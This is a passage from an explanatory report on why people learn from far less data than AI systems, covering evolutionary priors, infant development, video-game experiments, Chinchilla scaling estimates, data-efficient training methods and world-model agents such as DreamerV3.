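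An animal that shows an ability early may still have learned it quickly, which is why fostering experiments are useful. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and young mice raised by mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. This is good evidence that genes can specify a complex sequence of movements. Rats, by contrast, are born able to make maps of their surroundings but have to learn the map for each new environment. When a pup first explores outside the nest, some of its neurons immediately start to act as a map, each firing at a particular place.

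The same combination may apply to people and faces. Babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys raised without ever seeing a face prefer faces when they first see them. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists the response of fetuses to face-like shapes as an example of inborn behaviour. A baby still has to learn which face is its mother's.

Claims about objects and number are harder to assess, because the evidence is how long babies look at things. In an experiment Karen Wynn published in 1992, five-month-olds saw a doll on a stage. A screen then hid the doll, and a hand placed a second one behind the screen. The babies looked longer when the screen dropped to show one doll than when it showed two. Wynn concluded that they could work out simple sums and were surprised by the wrong answer. Critics replied that the babies may have looked longer at one doll because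 they had seen one doll at the start, and babies sometimes prefer to look at familiar things. Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Researchers have similar arguments about experiments in which solid objects appear to pass through each other.

Even if Wynn was right about what the babies understood, they may not have been born understanding it. A five-month-old has been awake for about 1,500 hours and could have learned by then that dolls don't vanish. Studies of newborns and of animals raised in controlled conditions provide stronger evidence of innate abilities, but mostly of ones that are simpler and evolutionarily older than arithmetic.

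Generalising from colts to people is also risky, because people are born helpless and spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. Shuvaev and colleagues admit that their simple model of selection, in which newborns that perform better survive more often, doesn't explain why some mammals stay helpless for so long.

### Inborn rewards

Evolution could also help people learn by determining what they find rewarding, which requires no inborn skill. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work at Google DeepMind, put this idea to Patel in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Language models mostly train on one simple loss. Marblestone has what he calls a personal hunch that the brain has many losses and rewards, which are specific to different regions and switch on at different stages of development, acting as a curriculum.

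Most of what people care about didn't exist when their genes evolved. Marblestone gives the example of his embarrassment at the thought that Yann LeCun might hear him describe LeCun's theory badly, even though no gene can refer to LeCun. He explains this with Steven Byrnes's idea that the brain has a part that learns and an older part that steers it. The older part has crude senses and might, for example, make a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards them. Other neurons learn to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. They draw on everything the person has learned about the world, including language, so the sentence "there's a spider on your back" can eventually activate them. The genome has to supply only the crude detector, the flinch and the instruction to learn to predict it.

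Ilya Sutskever, who heads the AI company SSI, made a related suggestion to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thinks emotions may shape what reinforcement learning calls a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is in. A learner with a good value function can drop a bad plan before it fails. The evidence here is a single case recalled from memory, and Sutskever himself says that a system without a value function could do everything a system with one can, only more slowly.

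The best experimental evidence concerns curiosity. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player must take many correct steps before scoring any points, so a system that learns only from the score has almost nothing to learn from. Two systems, Never Give Up and Agent57, also received a reward for reaching situations that were new to them, either in the current game or over their whole training. According to the LessWrong post, such rewards helped Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a common Atari test. This shows that the right inborn reward can make an otherwise hopeless task learnable. It doesn't show that Agent57 learned as quickly as a person, because the test compares only scores, not the amount of practice needed to reach them.

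Byrnes, whose theory Marblestone relies on, apparently doesn't think rewards explain most of the gap. According to the post, he attributes it mainly to an undiscovered form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a learner predicts the results of its actions and uses the predictions to plan. In his own comments, he adds that brains keep learning throughout life and that cortical circuits look nothing like transformer layers. If he is right, evolution still produced the human advantage, through a learning algorithm. Either the rewards or the algorithm would fit easily in the genome's 0.76 gigabytes, so we can't use the genome's size to choose between the two explanations.

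### How much of the gap this could explain

How much evolution can contribute to a skill depends heavily on how old the skill is. Erdil argues that natural selection has had time to refine perception and movement but not abstract reasoning, and uses this to explain Moravec's paradox, the observation that the tasks easiest for people are often the hardest for machines. On that view, evolution should account for much of the human advantage in seeing and handling objects, but very little of it in programming. Patel makes the same point about recent skills, arguing that someone with an ordinary education can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers, while a pretrained model still needs large amounts of expert data for each new skill.

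Language falls in between. The best BabyLM networks, trained on about as many words as a child hears, come close to people on core grammar, so inborn knowledge of grammar can't be necessary to reach that level. It might still help with forming questions, which small networks do badly.

The transfer experiments give a rough idea of how much training can be saved when a new task draws on old abilities. Transfer from photographs to house numbers cut training about twentyfold. The reduction was in passes through the same images, so it measures computation as much as data, and a different pair of tasks would give a different figure. If a similar reduction applied to driving, it would account for a good part of the 70-fold difference that remained for Waymo after counting the teenager's earlier life. It would explain very little of the 150,000-fold ratio for language. Evolution could explain a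 gap that large, or fast learning on tasks with no evolutionary history, only if it had produced a much better way to learn, and nobody has yet identified one in the brain.

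## What people already know when they start a task

People start a task with what they have learned since birth as well as what evolution gave them. A simple classifier that sorts pictures into two groups directly from 1,000 pixel values has about 1,000 weights to set. If earlier learning has already reduced each picture to five useful features, it has only about five. The number of examples such a classifier needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so with the five features it needs about a two-hundredth as many. Similarly, someone driving a hired van for the first time already knows about lanes, brakes and other drivers, and only has to get used to the van's length and a different gear lever.

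If this is why people learn quickly, they should slow down when their earlier knowledge stops being useful.

### A video game with the clues removed

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested the role of prior knowledge with a browser game. The player climbs ladders and jumps between platforms to collect a key and reach a door. Touching a pink monster, landing on spikes or falling off the bottom restarts the game. The researchers made versions that each removed some of the clues people normally rely on but kept the same underlying structure and shortest solution. Each version had 120 new players, who were told only to finish quickly using the arrow keys.

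| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Background textures that look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
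| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Screen turned on its side, so things fall sideways | About 3 | More than in the original |
| Arrow keys reversed | About 3 | More than in the original |
| All the visual clues about objects hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. The decoys made the game harder because players could no longer tell which spots were worth investigating. Dubey and colleagues conclude that general assumptions, such as that distinct objects matter and that similar-looking things behave alike, help more than specific ones, such as that keys open doors. They add that babies seem to acquire these assumptions in roughly the order of their importance in the game, starting with a basic notion of objects by two months. The ranking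 comes from one game, though, and might differ in another.

Players moved almost at random when all the visual clues were hidden. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. The 20-minute average may therefore understate the difficulty.

The full game was too hard for the learning systems available, so the researchers tested a curiosity-driven reinforcement learning agent on a smaller one. People finished the small game in just under a minute, using about 3,000 key inputs, while the agent took about 4 million. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces a player could use made no significant difference to the agent. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because it used a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors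 across the whole picture. In other words, its designers had given it one of the human assumptions. (The averages cover only the runs in which the agent succeeded.)

This experiment can't show how an adult would learn with no prior knowledge, because even in the 20-minute version things still fell down, the left key still moved the player left, and players knew that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they had great trouble finishing the game themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. A cluttered screen might also tire or confuse people in ways that don't affect a network, so some of the slowdown may not come from lost knowledge.

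On the small game, the agent needed about 1,300 times as many inputs as people did. On the full game, hiding all the visual clues slowed people down about elevenfold. As a rough estimate, if hiding the clues had slowed them as much on the small game, the agent would still have needed about 120 times as many inputs as they did. People's remaining advantage could come from knowledge they could still use without the clues or from a better way of learning.

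Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her. This ended the game, so they missed rewards hidden in the empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Giving a machine the same knowledge

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, ran the converse experiment. They built an agent called EMPA that starts with human-like assumptions about objects, physics and goals. It assumes, for example, that objects affect each other only on contact, that objects of the same kind behave the same way, and that some of them chase or avoid others. It receives a list of the objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to learn to see. It then repeats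 three steps:

1. It scores possible sets of rules by how well they explain what has happened so far.
2. It looks for kinds of objects that it hasn't yet seen touch, and makes bringing them together a goal.
3. It uses the most probable rules to imagine the results of different actions, then picks a plan that leads towards a win or an informative collision.

With only ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible sets of rules. For that many sets, the bound given earlier in this report is about 895 examples, with the same ε of 0.1 and δ of 0.05. People generally finish these games within 1,000 actions. The close match is partly coincidence, since the bound assumes random examples and people choose what to try.

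The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games in which every object was a plain coloured square. They scored efficiency by multiplying the share of levels completed by the number of levels completed per action. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games and higher than theirs on about two-thirds of the 90. DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning system, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA finished all five levels in fewer than 1,000 steps, while DDQN took 250,000 steps to finish two and did not finish the rest within a million.

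Being within a factor of ten is a loose standard for matching people. EMPA also had an advantage, because the game paused until EMPA chose its next move but kept running while people thought.

EMPA's assumptions about rules weren't enough by themselves. It failed to win many of the games when the researchers replaced its directed exploration with random exploration, or removed several of its planning shortcuts. Those exploration and planning methods also depend on knowing about objects and goals, so the experiment can't cleanly separate what EMPA knows from how it learns.

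EMPA combines known methods of inference and search, so its success counts against the idea that fast learning always needs an undiscovered algorithm. It doesn't prove that a neural network with the same knowledge would learn as fast, because EMPA isn't a neural network. Its assumptions also fit these games unusually well, since the games are written in the same language that EMPA uses to describe possible rules. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work where the fit is worse. A kitchen robot, for example, doesn't receive a list of objects, and a wet plate may not behave like a dry one.

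### The practice behind walking

Much of people's early experience with physical skills comes in infancy, so it is easy to overlook. Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, watched children aged 12 to 19 months during free play and counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. Six hours of that a day would be about 14,000 steps and 100 falls. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* gives a lower figure of about 9,000 steps a day, or more than 800,000 in three months. Neither figure includes the kicking and crawling that come before the first step, and researchers don't know how much of that a baby needs.

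The variety of this practice matters as well as the amount. Infants walk in short bursts, along curves, sideways and backwards, even when nothing is in their way. Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues (2018), in *Variety Wins*, trained one team of simulated football-playing robots on paths recorded from infants and other teams on straight lines, circles or squares. The infant-trained team consistently beat each of the others over 1,000 matches. All the robots started with a working walking program and adjusted only 25 of its settings, so the study tested how they improved a walk rather than how they learned one from nothing. The result suggests that a child would learn less from the same number of steps in a straight line.

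*Learning to Move* (Adolph, 2008) reports that all this practice lets experienced crawlers and walkers judge slopes and gaps of a kind they have never met before. In one experiment, walkers wore shoulder packs filled with either feathers or lead. A child who would walk down a 20-degree slope with the light pack might attempt only a 16-degree slope with the heavy one. The children had not practised with lead weights, but they knew enough about balancing on two feet to adapt quickly.

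But the knowledge didn't carry over from one posture to the next. New walkers who avoided a 36-degree slope when crawling tried to walk down the same slope moments later. Babies who could move sideways while holding a rail judged precisely how far they could reach across a gap in the rail, but stepped straight into 90-centimetre gaps in the floor. Adolph found that learning to judge such risks took just as long in each new posture.

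Counting all of a teenager's 93,000 waking hours as preparation for driving may overstate their relevant experience. Much of that time may be no more useful for driving than crawling experience is to a new walker. But driving depends heavily on seeing and on predicting other people, and these skills probably carry over better than balance does.

### Networks that start with knowledge

Pretraining is the closest machine equivalent to a person's earlier life. (Some developers also pretrain robots on videos of people.) *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly eight pretrained reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their thinking before they answer, can learn unfamiliar games of the kind EMPA played. The models received each object's colour and position as text, and could look back over their earlier moves and reasoning. Their weights never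 changed, so all the learning took place in context.

The researchers counted the steps each system took to win a level for the first time and compared these counts with those of 32 people. On their measure, zero means the spread of results is identical to people's. DeepSeek V4-Pro came closest at 0.28, followed by EMPA at 0.49 and DDQN at 3.07. A model with only general pretraining therefore learned at a more human-like speed than an agent designed for these games.

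The models were less reliable, however, solving between 11% and 65% of the levels, compared with 75% for people and 64% for EMPA. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because people had 60 seconds per level and the models had a limited number of steps. People were also better at using what they had just learned. After their first win on a level, they took a median of 32 steps to win it again, while the models took 45 to 88. Some models repeated their original route even after describing a shorter one, although larger models did this less.

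There are other reasons for caution. The prompt included general hints about how such games work, and the models received text descriptions, so they didn't have to interpret pictures. Botos and colleagues couldn't control what was in the training data, which may have included the games' rules. They found that the models' internal activity predicted people's brain activity about ten times better than the reinforcement learning agents' did. But this reflected how the models represented the current state of the game, so it isn't evidence that the models learn the way people do.

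Researchers can also give a network prior knowledge more deliberately, through meta-learning. They pick a family of small tasks and let the network learn one from a few examples. They then adjust its starting weights so that learning from the same examples would have produced a better result. After many such tasks, the starting weights act as a prior suited to that family.

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025), McCoy and Griffiths gave a neural network a prior for language by training it on artificial languages sampled from a hand-written prior. The network could then learn new formal patterns from limited data, much as a Bayesian model does. It could also learn aspects of English syntax from ordinary sentences, which is usually difficult for Bayesian models. This shows that a standard network can hold a useful prior for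 language. But the network first had to practice on many artificial languages, which children don't do, so the experiment doesn't explain how people acquire their own prior.

### The cost of each added skill

If earlier knowledge explains most of the gap, a pretrained model should learn new skills from little new data. Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that it can't, because each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to produce sample answers, marking schemes and explanations. The companies that supply this data advertise for specialists in jobs as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, but a model in reinforcement learning may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

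Patel also points out that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, according to the research group Epoch. He takes this as a sign that most of the progress comes from data, because competitors can train on a model's public outputs but can't copy its training methods so easily. This argument is indirect, since competitors might discover similar methods on their own.

A better reply is that Patel compares fast learning in people with slow learning in machines. A pretrained model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once, or learn a project's conventions within a session. As in the video games, the model is learning in context, and it can need about as few examples as a person does.

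A model loses what it learned from documentation when the session ends, so someone has to supply the documentation again in the next one. A programmer who learns a language remembers it and keeps improving for months. The model's input also has a limited length, so it can't keep adding to it indefinitely. To make a skill permanent, developers usually have to change the weights, and they need the expert data for that. The distinction between learning from the input and learning by changing the weights therefore answers only part of Patel's objection.

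Changing the weights doesn't always take much data, though. By its developer's account, the robot model GEN-1.5 needed only about five minutes of data per task. Those tasks were simple and probably similar to its pretraining data. Writing a company's legal filings involves far more situations, and the people who do it have usually had years of professional training on top of an ordinary education.

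Patel's evidence also shows how much data companies use, which may be much more than their models need. He says a company can afford to be very inefficient because it can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. Customers may also demand more reliability than one would expect of a person who has just learned the skill. The thousands of attempts use computation but need no new examples from people, so whether they count as data is disputed, as it is for AlphaStar's games against itself.

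A fairer comparison would give educated people and a pretrained model the same lessons in a skill new to both, then test them a week later without the materials. Patel cites no such test. His claim that people have a large advantage in lasting learning is plausible, but he hasn't shown how large the advantage is.

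## Using more computation on each example

A learner can also make up for a shortage of data by doing more work on each example. A piano student who gets one new piece a month learns far more from it by practising it every evening than by playing it through once. Developers can likewise make a network larger, so that it does more calculation on each example, or have it go over its experience many times, including in imagination.

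### What a larger network saves

Larger language models usually need less text to reach the same loss. The best-known estimate of how much less comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to their final losses. It is often called the Chinchilla formula, after a model they went on to build:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

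L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants estimated from the results. The three terms have different meanings:

- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain which word comes next
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text

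Training takes about 6ND calculations. Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of computation and divides it between size and text in the way that gives the lowest loss, which makes the model "compute-optimal". Making N 1% larger then means making D about 1% smaller. The size term falls by about α% and the data term rises by about β%. At the best split these two changes cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

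The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and together they add up to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now let N grow without limit. The size term vanishes, so the data term can grow to fill the space it leaves. If the infinitely large model needs D′ tokens to reach the same loss, then

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the saving is about 8.5-fold. It doesn't depend on A, B or E, and it is the same for compute-optimal models of every size.

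Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from a published plot, refitted the formula, and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their values, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, reduce the saving to about 7.1-fold. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of text and found both exponents equal to 0.353, which also gives a saving of about 7.1-fold.

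A network doesn't have to be infinite to get much of this benefit. These are the savings at equal loss with the corrected values, starting from a compute-optimal model:

| Size multiplied by | Text divided by | Training computation multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 160 |
| No limit | 7.1 | No limit |

The brain's size explains only a small part of why people need so little data, though some people offer it as the explanation. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel takes the brain to have 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) and the leading models to have about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is worth one parameter, the brain is 20 times as large. By the corrected formula, a model that much larger would need about a quarter of the text. Patel allows for a tenfold saving at infinite size, which he points out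 is still tiny compared with a gap of thousands or millions of times.

The saving can be much greater if the model isn't compute-optimal. Developers often train small models on a lot of text because small models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for a compute-optimal one. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the corrected formula implies that an infinitely large model would need about 170 times less text. The original formula implies about 80 times less. Developers' choice to save on running costs may therefore explain some of the difference between how much text people and models get.

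### Whether the formula limits other learners

The Chinchilla formula summarises one way of training one kind of network. Within that range, its advice on balancing model size against the amount of training text seems sound, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice held up under various changes to the original analysis. The formula is less dependable outside that range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions of loss get worse as new models use more computation than the ones it was fitted to.

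The formula fits particularly poorly when a huge network is trained on little text. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because their losses were far higher than the formula predicted. A person with 100 trillion synapses who has encountered 200 million words has only 0.000002 words per synapse. If ordinary training already does worse than predicted below 0.4, the real saving may be smaller than 7.1-fold.

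But a different way of training might do better. The formula assumes that the network sees each piece of text once, so D measures both the amount of text and the amount of practice. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the data term to both, since the network takes a limited number of training steps on a limited sample. Rereading a book adds practice without adding text, and the formula has no separate term for that extra practice.

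The constants also depend on the network's design. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), Teney, Jiang and colleagues tailored transformers to ordinary kinds of training data by tuning 128 numbers with the curve-fitting method described earlier. The tuned designs learned faster or reached better results on all seven datasets, which included web text, computer code and school mathematics. However, the networks were small, with 40 to 120 million parameters, and designs tuned for mathematics did worse than the standard one on language.

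Patel concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether". That is probably true, but it explains little about why. With the corrected β, halving B would cut the data needed 6.7-fold at the same network size and loss, almost as large a saving as making the network infinite. Making B about 78 times smaller would account for the entire 150,000-fold ratio for language. Better starting knowledge, more informative data or a better learning algorithm could each make B smaller, and we can't tell from the formula which is responsible.

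Equal loss may also be the wrong standard for comparing people with models. The LessWrong post notes that by 2022 language models were better than people at predicting the next word. A person who has heard 200 million words and writes good letters might have a worse loss on web text than a model that writes bad ones.

### Getting more from a fixed amount of text

Several groups have tested ways to get more from limited text by using more computation. The simplest is to train on the same text repeatedly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which up to four passes through a text were almost as good as the same amount of new text, but the gains shrank rapidly after that.

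Kim and colleagues looked for ways past this limit. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, the same as Patel's estimate for a person by adulthood, but did not restrict computation. With the usual settings, too many passes over the text made the models worse on new text because they began to memorise the training text. Too many parameters had the same effect, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

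Stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, largely solved this. The researchers used weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training, and the largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. Performance then kept improving with model size, and the best single model matched what the usual method would have achieved with 2.09 times as much text. The exponent for size was 1.02, compared with about 0.34 in the Chinchilla formula, which is good evidence that the formula's constants don't apply to every way of training.

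Ensembles helped more. An ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained networks. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the text in a different order, so it may pick up patterns that the others miss. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each cut the data needed by a factor of 3.75. Kim and colleagues estimate that infinitely many infinitely large models would cut it by a factor of 5.17. These savings are relative to a fairly strong version of the usual method, which could already repeat the text and use the best model size.

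Training an ensemble takes a lot of computation. By the researchers' rule of thumb, each of the five models would make 16 passes through the text, for a total of 80. *q0* (2026) tries to reduce this computation by collecting a varied set of models during hundreds of passes instead of training each one from scratch.

Kim and colleagues also took a model that already had broad pretraining and trained it further on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens together averaged 40.6% across three mathematics tests, while one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. They report this as a 17.5-fold reduction in data. But some of the gain came from processing fewer examples at a time, which raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5% with 4 billion tokens, before any repetition of the text or averaging across copies. The 73-billion-token model was trained without that change.

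Another approach is to have a network write extra training text. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found pairs of related documents in the original collection, trained a model to write one document in each pair from the other, and then used it to write new documents about the same subjects. From a discussion of coffee houses in San Diego, for example, it produced an essay about espresso machines. The model had learned only from the original collection, although the researchers needed a separate model to find related documents.

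They then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of real text and 75 billion of the new text. Its average accuracy was 2.32 percentage points higher than that of a model that only repeated the real text. A model with 20 times as much real text gained 5.54 points, so the new text gave 42% of that gain. Yang and colleagues say that accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of the amount of data. If so, adding the new text was equivalent to having about 3.5 times as much real text. The same calculation gives about 3 times for their larger experiment. The comparison leaves out the computation used to write the new documents. In the smaller experiment, 15.1% of the new documents contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of the real ones.

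Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, also trained language models on patterns on a small grid before training them on text. Each cell has one of ten values, and a fixed rule repeatedly updates it according to its neighbours. The rule is different for every sequence, so the model has to infer it from the pattern so far. After 164 million tokens of these patterns, models learned ordinary text up to 1.6 times faster and reached up to 6% lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Training first on the patterns helped more than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

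That result has held up poorly. Stern and colleagues reproduced a 5.4% improvement with the original setup. They then made the random starting values for the tokens smaller, which helped the ordinary model more and removed the difference. When the grid patterns shared a fixed amount of computation with text, they never lowered the final loss on text. As an addition to the text training, they helped when the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, close to what a child hears, but the benefit was gone by 1 billion. The models also forgot what they had learned from the grids once they trained on text.

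| Method | Saving in data | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely large model | 7.1 to 8.5 times | Extrapolated from the Chinchilla formula |
| Strong weight decay | 2.09 times | Measured by Kim and colleagues |
| Ensemble of five models | 3.75 times | Measured by Kim and colleagues |
| Infinite ensemble of infinitely large models | 5.17 times | Extrapolated by Kim and colleagues |
| Ensemble on mathematical text | 17.5 times | Measured, but helped by better settings |
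| Writing related documents | About 3 to 3.5 times | Converted from the accuracy figures of Yang and colleagues |
| Grid patterns before text | Up to 1.6 times | Benefit gone by 1 billion tokens in the retest by Stern and colleagues |

Multiplying these figures together would be wrong, because several of the methods probably give a network the same benefit. Even the largest figure is far too small to explain a 150,000-fold ratio.

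### Practising in imagination

An agent that acts can use computation in a further way, by predicting what would happen if it did something else. For this it needs a world model, a learned predictor of what will happen next. DreamerV3, a system from 2023, is a good example. It repeats five steps:

1. It acts in the real environment, or a game, and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward it got.
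2. It trains the world model on these records. The model compresses each observation into a short code, then learns to predict the next code and the reward from the current code and the action.
3. It picks a stored moment and imagines what would follow, with its policy choosing the actions and the world model predicting the results.
4. It changes the policy so that actions with good imagined results become more likely.
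5. It acts again with the new policy, and the new records help to correct mistakes in the world model.

The imagined sequences are short, so the agent also learns a value function. After H imagined steps, it scores the sequence as

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1)r_H + γ^H × V

where each r is a predicted reward, V is the value function's estimate of the reward still to come, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A chess player does much the same when they look three moves ahead and then judge whether the position looks good.

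Imagination can multiply an agent's experience. If the agent returns to each stored moment 100 times and imagines 15 steps each time, it gets 1,500 imagined steps for every real one. But imagined practice is only as good as the world model. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can pull a cup through a table, the robot may learn to try it.

According to the LessWrong post, DreamerV3 matched or beat specialised methods on more than 150 tasks using the same settings. It was also the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations or a planned series of easier tasks. Finding a diamond takes thousands of decisions, and the rewards along the way are rare.

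### Two hours of Atari and 2,500 hours of Minecraft

EfficientZero V2 (2024) uses its world model to plan each move as well as to learn. It picks several possible actions, simulates where they lead, and concentrates on the promising ones. It also reprocesses old experience with its latest model and policy, so it can learn something new from the same two minutes of play.

Its developers tested it on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, for each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human benchmark scores 1, its average was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. It beat the human score on 15 games. The average is misleading, because a few huge wins pull it up:

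| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | About 70,000 |

On nine of the games, the human benchmark beat every deep reinforcement learning system in the comparison. According to the LessWrong post, most of these games have rare rewards, large mazes to explore or long waits for the right moment. The games that the systems won easily were mostly fast, with frequent rewards.

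An agent that has never found a reward can't learn what to aim for just by imagining more games, because its world model has no data from which to predict a reward. People usually have some idea of what to aim for before they start, which is why Dubey and colleagues' players went for the key before the door. EfficientZero V2 shows that a network can learn some games from about two hours of play with no earlier knowledge, but people may still do well because of what they already know.

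Dreamer 4, from 2025, avoided the problem of exploration by learning from 2,500 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, along with their mouse and keyboard actions. It practised only inside its own world model, not in the game. According to the post, it was the first agent to get diamonds this way, and it did much better than earlier systems trained on 100 times as much data.

When the world model was trained on all the video but only 100 hours of mouse and keyboard records, it still learned most of what it could learn about the effects of actions from the full set of records. It learned how the game looks and behaves from the rest of the video, which had no action records.

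This is far less data than earlier systems used, but 2,500 hours is still a lot. A person playing four hours a day would take about 1.7 years to play that much. The players in the recordings also already knew how to play, so the agent didn't have to discover which tools it needed to mine a diamond.

### Known methods or a missing algorithm

The LessWrong post argues that methods like these, together with larger networks and better starting knowledge, can explain most of the gap. On this view, people need less data partly because the brain does a great deal of computation on it, and machines could do the same with a similar or greater amount of computation. Today's language models mostly don't, because text has been plentiful, so developers have had little reason to make them learn more from each page.

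Their reinforcement learning uses only real attempts at problems, with no imagined practice in a world model either. A commenter on the post points out that this makes sense for programming because running the code usually takes less computation and is more accurate than imagining what it would do. This reasoning doesn't apply to tasks where each real attempt is slow or expensive.

Byrnes agrees that such methods help someone with limited data and plenty of computing power, but he thinks they are mostly irrelevant to comparing people with machines, because time a person spends imagining, such as playing chess in their head, is time not spent on new experience. Another commenter asked whether the brain might run unconscious simulations much faster than real life. Byrnes said he didn't find that plausible but didn't have time to explain why.

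Suppose someone spent eight hours a night replaying the day's 16 waking hours at 20 times normal speed. They would get ten hours of replayed experience for each real hour, so a teenager's 20 hours of driving practice would become 220. That would help, but the ratio is far below the 1,500 imagined steps per real step in the example above. For replay to explain most of the human advantage, the brain would have to replay much faster, do it all day long, or learn far more from each replay than a network does.

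Byrnes prefers the explanation mentioned earlier, an undiscovered form of model-based reinforcement learning. He grants that one could consistently explain the brain as just a language model with 100 trillion parameters, but he thinks this is wrong. One of his reasons is that pretraining trains a model to reproduce other people's text, and the brain doesn't learn by true imitation.

The missing algorithm could also be a better rule for changing the connections. Networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error by passing information backwards through the layers. The brain probably doesn't do this, since neurons have no obvious way of sending such precise signals back. But the LessWrong post argues that the brain's rule is probably no better. Neurons have to learn from noisy, local signals, and a method designed for those limits would have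 no particular advantage on a computer without them. The substitutes for backpropagation researchers have proposed so far often take more computation and work less well in large networks.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the post also says that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, particularly for building a world model that is useful across many tasks. One candidate is planning at several timescales. A person can decide to drive to the shops without imagining every turn of the wheel, while agents such as DreamerV3 simulate one small step at a time. Nobody has yet shown a world model that covers nearly as wide a range of situations as a language model can discuss.

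Byrnes and the post disagree more sharply about how much hardware training would take. Byrnes guesses that a machine with human-level intelligence could be trained from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card, while the post's estimate is at least about 1,000 times that. His guess rests mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does, and only slightly on how little data people need. So even strong evidence about sample efficiency wouldn't settle how much hardware is needed, or what that means for when such machines will arrive.

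I think the post is right about fast games with frequent rewards, where known methods already learn from about as much play as a person might get. Its case is much weaker for language, where the measured savings are mostly below fivefold, and for long tasks with rare rewards. Known methods might work there too if someone combined them on a large enough scale, but no one has shown this yet.

### What fits in a car or a robot

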